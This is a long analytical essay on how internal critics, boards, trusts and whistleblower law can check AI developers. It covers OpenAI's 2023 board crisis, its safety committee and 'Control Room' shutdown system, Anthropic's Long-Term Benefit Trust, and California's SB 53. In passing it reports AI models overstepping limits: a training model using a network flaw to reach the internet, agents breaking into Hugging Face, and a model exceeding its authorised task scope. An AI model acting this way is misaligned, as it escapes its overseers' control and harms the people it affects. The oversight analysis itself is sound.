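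Appointing a devil's advocate can still help. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) reports an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The procedure seems to help people who already disagree to say so, which suggests that a company should give the role to someone who already has doubts and let that person choose what to object to. If nobody has doubts, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* recommends that someone spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it.

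### How much of this applies to a company

The students in these experiments were mostly strangers of equal status who met once and had nothing at stake. Those in the 1969 study were also all women. A safety researcher has known her colleagues for years, and one of them can cancel her project.

Some of the differences suggest that critics in a company could do better than the laboratory minorities. The slides were blue, so the actors had to defend a false claim with no evidence, whereas a researcher can show her colleagues the model giving instructions for a pathogen. She also has more time, and Prislin points out that most experiments measure the effect of one appeal or one meeting, while minorities outside the laboratory usually need years to have an effect.

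Hierarchy, by contrast, can weaken a critic's influence. In the colour experiment, each student won over added one more green answer, but a critic in a company can win over nine colleagues out of ten and still lose because the tenth is the chief executive. Simply Psychology describes a 2018 experiment in which online groups abandoned an agreed name for something once about 25% of members consistently used another. Critics should not rely on that tipping point in a hierarchy, because the participants were trying to match one another. A similar tipping point might change whether engineers routinely report strange test results, but it would not by itself change a release date.

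The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a company, but the comparisons are more useful. In a company too, a consistent objection is probably more effective than a wavering one, and a sincere objector is probably more effective than an appointed one. Neither finding shows a critic how to deal with a leader who listens politely but changes nothing.

### The domesticated dissenter

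James Thomson saw such leaders up close. He worked on East Asian policy at the State Department from 1961 to 1964, then spent two years on the National Security Council staff at the White House, according to the Overseas Press Club of America. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked why a government with so many doubters had kept expanding the war.

Part of Thomson's answer was that the government "domesticated" its dissenters by making them feel at home. His superior at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed the acceptance. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". George Ball, a senior State Department official, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and made his case from time to time at his colleagues' request. The escalation continued, but Ball could feel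 that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had heard the other side.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap" that kept officials quiet without threats. Their influence depended on a reputation for being effective, and they would use it up by opposing the president on an issue they couldn't win. So they gave way on the current question to stay effective for a later one, and then had the same reason to give way again. The trap also kept them from resigning, since they could no longer prevent even small mistakes once they left.

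Officials who did not fit the role could fare worse. The New York Review of Books recounts that Chester Bowles, Thomson's former boss, proposed neutralising all of Southeast Asia. His colleagues dismissed the idea as "imaginative" and premature, and the administration later moved him to a lesser post.

Thomson's account is one participant's memory, and he had been a dissenter himself. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. It is also possible that Johnson listened to Ball with an open mind and simply disagreed. A single rejected objection looks much the same either way, so an observer has to compare a number of decisions. In an AI company, these would be signs of domestication:

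- Everyone knows who will object. The agenda has a slot for it, the critic may have an affectionate nickname, and nobody else has objected for a year.
- The objection leaves no trace in the decision. The release date, the conditions and the test plan are the same in the final version as in the draft.
- Executives use the critic as evidence of a careful process. Asked about a risk, they reply that they have people who disagree strongly, and don't say what those people changed.
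- Objections become milder as they rise through the company. A researcher's first memo calls the model unsafe, and the version that reaches the chief executive mentions "remaining uncertainties".
- The critics are saving their influence for something more important. Ask them which decision they would spend it on, and ask again after that decision.

None of these is proof, because critics can be wrong and a sound process will overrule many objections. The draft and final documents are the best evidence, since an outsider can compare them without judging anyone's sincerity. Evan Hubinger's public agreement with Jacob Coxon, for example, could mean that Anthropic's staff are independent or that the company is comfortable with its doves. It would help to know what Anthropic changed afterwards.

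### A formal channel for dissent

One way to avoid domestication is to take the objection out of the meeting and oblige someone to answer it in writing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, does this through its differing professional opinions programme. An employee can use it to challenge a position that the agency has already adopted. Its Management Directive 10.159 sets out the procedure, which in outline goes like this:

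1. The employee first discusses the disagreement informally with managers.
2. If that fails, the employee files a written opinion, which describes the agency's position, why it is wrong and what could follow from it.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
4. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and reports to the manager, who decides and explains the decision in writing.
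5. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to a higher level, usually the NRC's executive director for operations.

The NRC publishes a summary of the outcome, and the employee can ask it to release the full file.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 arguing that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant ran throughout. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success with his warnings about cracked steam generator tubes. He first raised them in the early 1990s, and in 2001 the agency's independent advisory committee agreed that some of his concerns needed more research.

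Two cases can't establish a success rate, so a company that copied the programme should publish how many opinions were filed, how many changed a decision and how long each took. It should also ask the people who filed them what happened next. The NRC forbids retaliation, yet some employees said in a 2018 internal study that they believed voicing a differing view had damaged their careers.

The programme still gives a critic things Ball never had, including a panel of people who did not make the decision, a written answer and a right of appeal. It also covers disputes where nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI lets employees report suspected breaches of its framework, but that would not help someone who thinks the company followed it and still made a bad judgement.

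Its weaknesses would matter more at an AI developer. The manager who decides often runs the office whose position is disputed, and filing an opinion doesn't suspend anything. Peck waited more than a year for his final answer, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. An AI company would have to answer a dissent within days or delay the release until it had answered.

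### Ten people in a careless company

Formal channels require a company willing to set them up. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a developer that is unwilling. It talks about the risks of AI but does not take seriously the danger that its models will act against its intentions. Ten of its employees take that danger seriously, but they have little political capital and the company is in a hurry.

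Shlegeris argues that these ten could still reduce the risk substantially if they asked for very little. He assumes that the company, like many startups, largely lets people do whatever they are willing to do themselves. The ten then have to be easier for the company to tolerate than to fire. Their measures can use only perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and must demand almost nothing of colleagues, who will undo any measure that makes their own work harder. People outside the company can help by developing methods for the ten to introduce. The ten can also collect evidence of danger, which might make the company more willing to act.

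Several people who replied to the post thought Shlegeris had overestimated this influence. One objected that the group could do "approximately zero useful things" without changing anyone else's work, since even getting information means bothering someone. The same person estimated that the group's share of computing power would be closer to 0.3%, and doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, though ten very well-chosen ones might. Shlegeris's side conceded that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

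His strategy looks a lot like Thomson's effectiveness trap, since the ten keep their place by not opposing anything that matters to the company. It makes more sense for them than it did for the doubters in Washington, because they want to carry out precautions themselves, and a modest request can achieve that. Ball wanted to stop a war, which no modest request could do. Ten employees who want to stop a release are in Ball's position. They may make the company safer, but they are hardly a check on it, because the arrangement lasts only while they avoid conflicts that cost the company money.

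Even the modest version could fail if the company divides its staff into silos. The ten would have to persuade someone on each risky project to do the work for them, and they might not know which projects are risky. One reply suggested that automation might let a company keep its most sensitive work within a small trusted circle. Another pointed out that silos can form without anyone planning them, because information already spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people.

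Silos may also weaken the group itself. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment with online networks in which seven members of each group held a minority view. These members drifted towards the majority more slowly, and moved it further in their own direction, when the researchers connected them more closely to one another. If a company tries to spread concern for safety by putting one worried researcher in each of ten teams, those researchers will probably hold out longer when they also meet regularly.

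The company might also conclude that people who worry about these risks cause trouble, and stop hiring them. It could do this without dismissing anyone or overruling an objection, and could truthfully say that it had never silenced a critic. The ten could still become eight, then five, as members left for other jobs, even if they kept all their small successes.

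## Find out who inside the company can stop a release

Shlegeris's ten employees keep their positions by never blocking a release. Other people at each developer have the formal power to block one, and they are usually easy to name because companies record such powers in a charter, bylaws or a safety framework. It is harder to tell whether they could use this power.

A veto holder has to learn of a decision before it takes effect, understand the evidence well enough to defend a refusal, and keep the post afterwards. Suppose Larkfield's charter lets its outside directors block any release. If they meet every quarter and the company releases a model every month, customers will already be using most of the models by the time the directors can veto them. If the chief executive writes the only report they read, they depend on her for the evidence they would need to overrule her. If they block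 a release that both staff and investors want, they may lose their seats within days and the company may release the model anyway.

OpenAI's directors faced something close to that last case in November 2023, although they were trying to remove the chief executive rather than stop a release.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity. In 2019 it set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise money, which the charity's board controlled. On paper, few boards in the technology industry were as independent of their investors. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, and not to investors. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive or remove a fellow director. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

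Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them. The six who remained were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

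On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed him.

The investors could not vote the directors out, so they applied pressure in other ways. Some looked into suing. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That sale was now in doubt, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and wanted Altman back. When talks over his return failed on Sunday, the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,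 announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

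Altman was back by the end of Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors won some concessions, since neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first and the new board commissioned an outside investigation.

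The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board when the summary came out.

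Toner gave a different account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *The Optimist*, by the journalist Keach Hagey (2025), describes one such episode. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the papers, she found approval for only one. If these accounts are right, the summary separates trust from safety too sharply, because directors can't judge a model's release if they can't rely on what they are told about its tests.

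The crisis is weaker evidence about safety vetoes than people often assume, because the staff were reacting to an unexplained sacking shortly before many of them expected to sell their shares, not to evidence that a model was dangerous. If the board had refused to release one model and shared the test results, the same employees might have been divided. But the episode does show that the board's legal authority gave it little power once staff, investors and the main supplier all opposed it and the staff could get jobs elsewhere.

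### What a veto costs the people who use it

Other boards could draw the lesson that it is safer to leave a veto alone. A small calculation shows when that would be rational.

Suppose a board expects a release to do 5 units of harm, and values the vetoes it might use in future at 4. If it blocks the release, there is some chance *p* that others will reverse the decision and replace the board. The model then goes out anyway and the future vetoes are lost. If the veto holds, the board prevents the harm and keeps its powers. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gain is:

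Gain from using the veto = (1 − *p*) × 5 − *p* × 4

With a 60% chance of reversal, this comes to 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, and the board doesn't use its veto. At 40%, it comes to 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = +1.4, and the board should use it. The break-even point is *p* = 5/9, or about 56%. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference in the board's behaviour depends entirely on how much support it expects. An outsider who sees a veto go unused for three years can't tell from that alone whether the releases were safe or the directors were weak.

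The calculation resembles the effectiveness trap that Thomson saw in Washington, and its flaw is that it values the board's future vetoes at 4. If the board expects the chance of reversal to remain at 60%, it will face the same calculation next time and stay silent again. A veto that the board will never use prevents nothing, except by bluff. If the future vetoes are worth zero, blocking the release now is worth 0.4 × 5 = +2, even though the block will probably fail. Waiting makes sense only if the board has reason to think it will be stronger later, for example because a new law is about to take effect or two sympathetic directors are about to join.

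The model also treats the chance of reversal as fixed, though much of it depends on the board. OpenAI's directors could have gathered evidence they could make public, warned Microsoft, and lined up a successor who wanted the job. They kept their plan secret because they reasonably feared that Altman would organise against them, but the secrecy left them without allies when they needed them.

A board can usually take a milder step than blocking a release, such as delaying it. Suppose a four-week delay for more tests would prevent only 2 of the 5 units of harm and carry a 15% chance of a revolt, which counts as a loss of 4 units. The delay's expected value is 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 4 = +1.1 units, so a board too weak to block the model should still postpone it.

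The formula omits several other factors, some of which make a veto less useful and some more. The board may be wrong about the harm, so that a successful veto deprives the public of a useful product. A rival may release something similar a month later, so that the veto prevents less harm than the assumed 5. Directors also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, which makes them less willing to use a veto than the formula implies. But executives who fear a veto may withdraw a bad plan before it reaches the board, so a veto can be effective even if nobody has ever used it. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the harm from an unreleased model to one significant figure. The useful part of the exercise is asking any veto holder what would happen to them the week after they used it.

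### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's answer to that question has changed since 2023. On 28 October 2025 the company completed a restructuring. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the business, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Campaigners had fought the plan for months. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop it. Both let it proceed on written conditions, among them these:

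- The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair may not sit on the board of the business.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- On safety and security questions, directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
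- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

This committee can veto a release, a power the similarly named Safety Advisory Group lacks. It can refuse even a model that meets every published requirement, so it would keep its power if OpenAI loosened the Preparedness Framework. And because that power rests partly on an agreement with two public officials, OpenAI's leaders can't remove it just by quietly editing a policy document.

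The people who hold the veto are less separate from the company than the structure suggests. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Delaware's conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who served only on its board. Kolter is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and can judge the technical evidence, but the committee gets most of that evidence from the company. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. His discretion is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the veto works.

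The conditions may not be permanent either. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of OpenAI's structure who would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to get a good price for its shares on the stock market. This is speculation, and nobody has made such a request, but the conditions would be most expensive to keep when OpenAI sells those shares. California may not be inclined to agree, since its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. The suit does show that at least one of the officials who set the conditions is willing to take OpenAI to court, which the directors of 2023 could not have counted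 on.

### The requirements of November 2026

OpenAI's newest rules put a check far below the board, in the software that runs its experiments. They do so because a committee of directors meets only occasionally, while training runs through the night and a research model can do damage long before anyone proposes to release it.

On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing a task well. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in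 aviation and nuclear power, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI developers could not yet match the rigour of those industries.

By November part of this was in force. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how the system that OpenAI calls Control Room works:

1. A researcher links the job to an approved safety case. OpenAI requires this for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps.
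2. The job's code requests an identification number from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number along, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system finds a problem and decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the number as terminated and refuses all further output, within 35 seconds.

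If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. OpenAI also built the switch into the shared software that runs the models, because researchers constantly rewrite their experiment code and might leave out a safeguard, deliberately or not.

For a critic, the approval in step 1 matters more than the shutdown in step 4, because work can't start until somebody agrees to it. In most companies, work continues until somebody objects, and the objector has to overrule a colleague. A reviewer who is unhappy with a safety case can decline to sign it, which takes far less courage than stopping a project with a launch date and, in the veto calculation, carries a much lower chance of revolt.

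How much this helps depends on who approves the safety cases. If the head of the research team approves the team's own, the signature is a formality. If a separate group approves them, and a refused team can't turn to a friendlier approver, that group has a veto over training, which no outside critic has ever had. Anyone assessing OpenAI should ask who the approvers are, who appoints them, who can overrule them, and how many safety cases they have refused, since a year without a refusal would be a bad sign.

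OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* extends the approach beyond research. An approver would be most useful when a model moves from research to internal deployment. Models in research have no live access to the internet, according to IT之家's summary of the post. Once OpenAI's staff start to use a model, it may get access to much of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. OpenAI concedes that the process will slow its releases. But it wrote these requirements itself, and unlike the committee's veto, they are not among the conditions agreed with the attorneys general in 2025.

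### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power to choose its directors instead of power over its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that ordinary corporate law makes directors answer only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic therefore made the trust a shareholder, with a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it choose a few directors at first and a majority within four years.

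Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This makes it hard for a chief executive to pack the trust with allies, but it also means that nobody outside the group can remove an inattentive trustee without changing the trust's rules.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document in which it offered shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

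| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (a single share) | Electing and removing the majority of directors |
| F | The seven founders jointly (a single share) | The other directors and general matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| A | Public investors, and the founders individually | The same matters as class F, with the remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
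| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their joint share. If they can't agree, the share generally follows the split among class A votes. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share loses its power after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the company would buy the founders' share back for nothing after a further 450 days. Once that share is gone, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so an outside buyer would need years to replace them all.

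Anthropic warns public investors in its prospectus that their votes generally won't affect the outcome. That removes investor pressure of the kind OpenAI's board faced in 2023, at least where it works through votes. Large investors and suppliers can still refuse to put in more money or rent out more computers.

Can the trust stop a release? It has no direct power to do so. The final prospectus separates the trust's job of appointing and advising from the directors' job of running the company, and the trustees do not set strategy. Nor can they dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Trustees who wanted to block a dangerous model would have to go the long way round:

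1. They find out about the planned release. The 2023 rules entitle them to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, and it is not obvious that a new model counts as one.
2. They try to persuade the directors they appointed, who have to use their own judgement and may disagree.
3. They remove those directors and appoint others.
4. The new majority orders the chief executive to wait, or replaces him.

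A trust could conceivably complete all four steps in the 27 days between the first warning about GPT-6 Astra and its release, but only if it had candidates ready and the trustees agreed from the start. The 2023 account makes clear that Anthropic did not design the trust for this. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of daily decisions and deal with rare, extreme events, mostly by giving directors a reason to take the public interest seriously. A director who knows that the trust can end his appointment may ask harder questions about a test report, though no outsider would see the effect. The trust would be more useful against a chief executive who was reckless for a year than against a single reckless release.

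Another limit is the trustees' lack of background in AI safety. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded an organisation that does technical research on AI safety. By October 2026, Lichtenberg writes, the trust had four members and a vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. None of them has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI companies, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trust's new right to ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports may partly make up for this, if the trustees use it.

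The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members KSL lists as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator has approved it. The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

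### Who can change the trust

The trust's power to appoint directors depends on rules that can be changed. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and didn't want to be stuck with a bad design, so it allowed for amendment. The trustees could agree on changes with the board or with the other shareholders. Under a provision that Fortune calls a "kill switch", a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

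Before the share offering, one route to such a change required 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated comparison of claims with documents. The thresholds may have changed since. If the founders' 50.1% now counts towards them, public investors could never reach a supermajority on their own, and only the founders and whoever they could persuade to join them could threaten the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can already overrule the trust if the employees vote with them, and employees do have votes on some protected matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

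If Mowshowitz is right, the trust has much the same weakness that OpenAI's board had in 2023. It is safe from shareholders who want a quicker profit, but if it tried to remove Dario Amodei, his co-founders and staff could rally to him, as OpenAI's staff rallied to Altman. Anthropic's insiders could then overrule the trust by a vote, without anyone threatening to resign. Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that the founders and employees are the people most likely to care about its mission, and that a trust nobody could correct would also be dangerous. But a critic who disagrees with the founders can't count on the trust to overrule them.

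### Google DeepMind and Meta

Councils of people inside the company review Google DeepMind's models, including one for the safety of very advanced AI led by co-founder Shane Legg. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure with more independence, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The parent company, Alphabet, has the final say, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes. A council member who opposes a release has to persuade Google's management or give way.

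At Meta, the person who can stop a release is Mark Zuckerberg. He is chair and chief executive and controls around 60% of the votes, so he can replace any director who tries to stop him. His power to stop a release is as secure as any in the industry and would survive a conflict with staff, investors and the board. But it doesn't help critics who can't convince him, because any care he takes with a model is his own choice.

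Compared with these two, OpenAI and Anthropic have made a considerable effort to give outsiders some power. No public record shows that either the committee or the trust has overruled a chief executive who wanted to release a model. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, relaying the report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, meaning that it sometimes exceeded the limits set for a task. OpenAI had recently seen what such behaviour could lead to when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and its 11-day halt over the escape of 20 September was still in force when the report appeared.

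OpenAI's staff ran the tests that produced the evidence. It is less clear who made the decision to halt. The reports attribute it to OpenAI as a company, and under the usual procedure Altman or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee could have ordered the halt, but it could equally have been informed afterwards or have supported a decision Altman had already made.

The surrounding facts suggest that the leaders made the choice themselves. They had already stopped training their best models that month. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises a later post in which Altman and Brockman described the September pause as OpenAI's decision and acknowledged that the company had lost ground to competitors because of it. Executives overruled by their own committee might describe the pause in the same way. But OpenAI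 also had ordinary reasons for caution, because politicians and reporters were watching for the next escape and another incident from a model that had failed its tests would have been very hard to explain.

A company in a close race gave up a planned release because of a test result, which is more than many critics would have predicted. The staff who produced that result had real influence, but the leaders they informed were ready to listen. A check also has to work on leaders who aren't, and this case doesn't show whether the staff could have influenced them.

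The most useful records for settling the matter would be the release plan from before the test results came in, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the date the Safety and Security Committee first discussed the model. If Altman wanted to go ahead in October and the committee refused, OpenAI has a working veto. If the committee first heard of the model after he had shelved it, the veto is still untested. It also matters who can put GPT-6.1 Astra back on the schedule. If Altman can do it without asking the committee, its release depends on his judgement. The decision covered only the public release, so OpenAI's staff may have kept using the model.

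## Check how employees who object are protected

OpenAI's staff ran the tests that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, and the company's leaders seem to have accepted the results. Employees need protection when leaders reject such results. Suppose that Ruth, a safety researcher at Larkfield's office in San Francisco, finds that the next model gives real help with a pathogen, and learns that the company will release it in nine days anyway. Her legal position depends on whether she tells her manager, uses an internal reporting channel, writes to the board, goes to a regulator or calls a reporter.

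### The conditions in California's law

Most of Ruth's protection comes from California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

The whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These include an injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as narrow. Ruth qualifies, but a product engineer who notices the same problem may not. Contractors don't qualify, although an analysis for the California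 Legislature shows that an earlier draft included them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Ruth's concern has to qualify too. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that Larkfield has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the employee doesn't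 have to show a clear violation of the law, but the threshold of harm is high. Ruth's pathogen result probably meets that threshold, but a finding that the model gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice probably would not.

### From her manager to a reporter

Ruth can tell her manager everything, because he is already cleared to see it and SB 53 protects what she tells anyone with authority over her. At this stage she is less likely to lose her job than to be given a dull project next quarter. She should put her concern in writing, with the date and the test results, because she may later have to prove what Larkfield knew.

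If her manager does nothing, she can use the internal channel. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. But if only four people ran the pathogen test, Larkfield can guess who made the report. The first monthly update could also arrive three weeks after the release.

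She might therefore write directly to a director. SB 53 doesn't name directors among the people she may safely tell, so a court might have to decide whether an outside director counts as someone with authority over her. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, says he lost his job because he took security concerns to the board. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

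SB 53 also protects reports to California's attorney general and to federal authorities. Ruth may include confidential information in her reports, and Larkfield cannot use a contract to stop her. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so a rival can't use that law to get Larkfield's test results.

It is less clear what the officials would do with her report. LawAI points out that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53's transparency rules, but Larkfield may not have broken any.

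The attorney general can also use other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the November lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman described the company's response to the incidents as "extensive and transparent", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the state is right about the subpoenas, an insider who could tell its lawyers which documents to demand would be very valuable.

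Ruth has the least protection if she calls a reporter. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the press, so Larkfield could dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidentiality or for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover disclosures to reporters. She takes less legal risk if she gives only her opinion of the company and no confidential facts, though the public will then have to take her word for it.

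If Larkfield dismisses Ruth for a protected report, she can sue. She has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Larkfield then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps Ruth because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can order temporary relief and make Larkfield pay her legal fees. But Tech Policy Press complains that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages and leaves the remedies ambiguous, which will make litigation slow and expensive.

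None of these remedies delays the release. Ruth may get her job back, but customers could have been using the model for months by then.

### Employees outside the safety team

An older California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53. The law doesn't protect employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

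SB 53 makes the older law more useful by requiring large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A product engineer who reasonably believes that Larkfield is breaking its framework therefore has a suspected violation of law to report, even though she is not a covered employee. But this protection depends on how Larkfield words the framework. If it replaces "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release", she may no longer have a violation to report.

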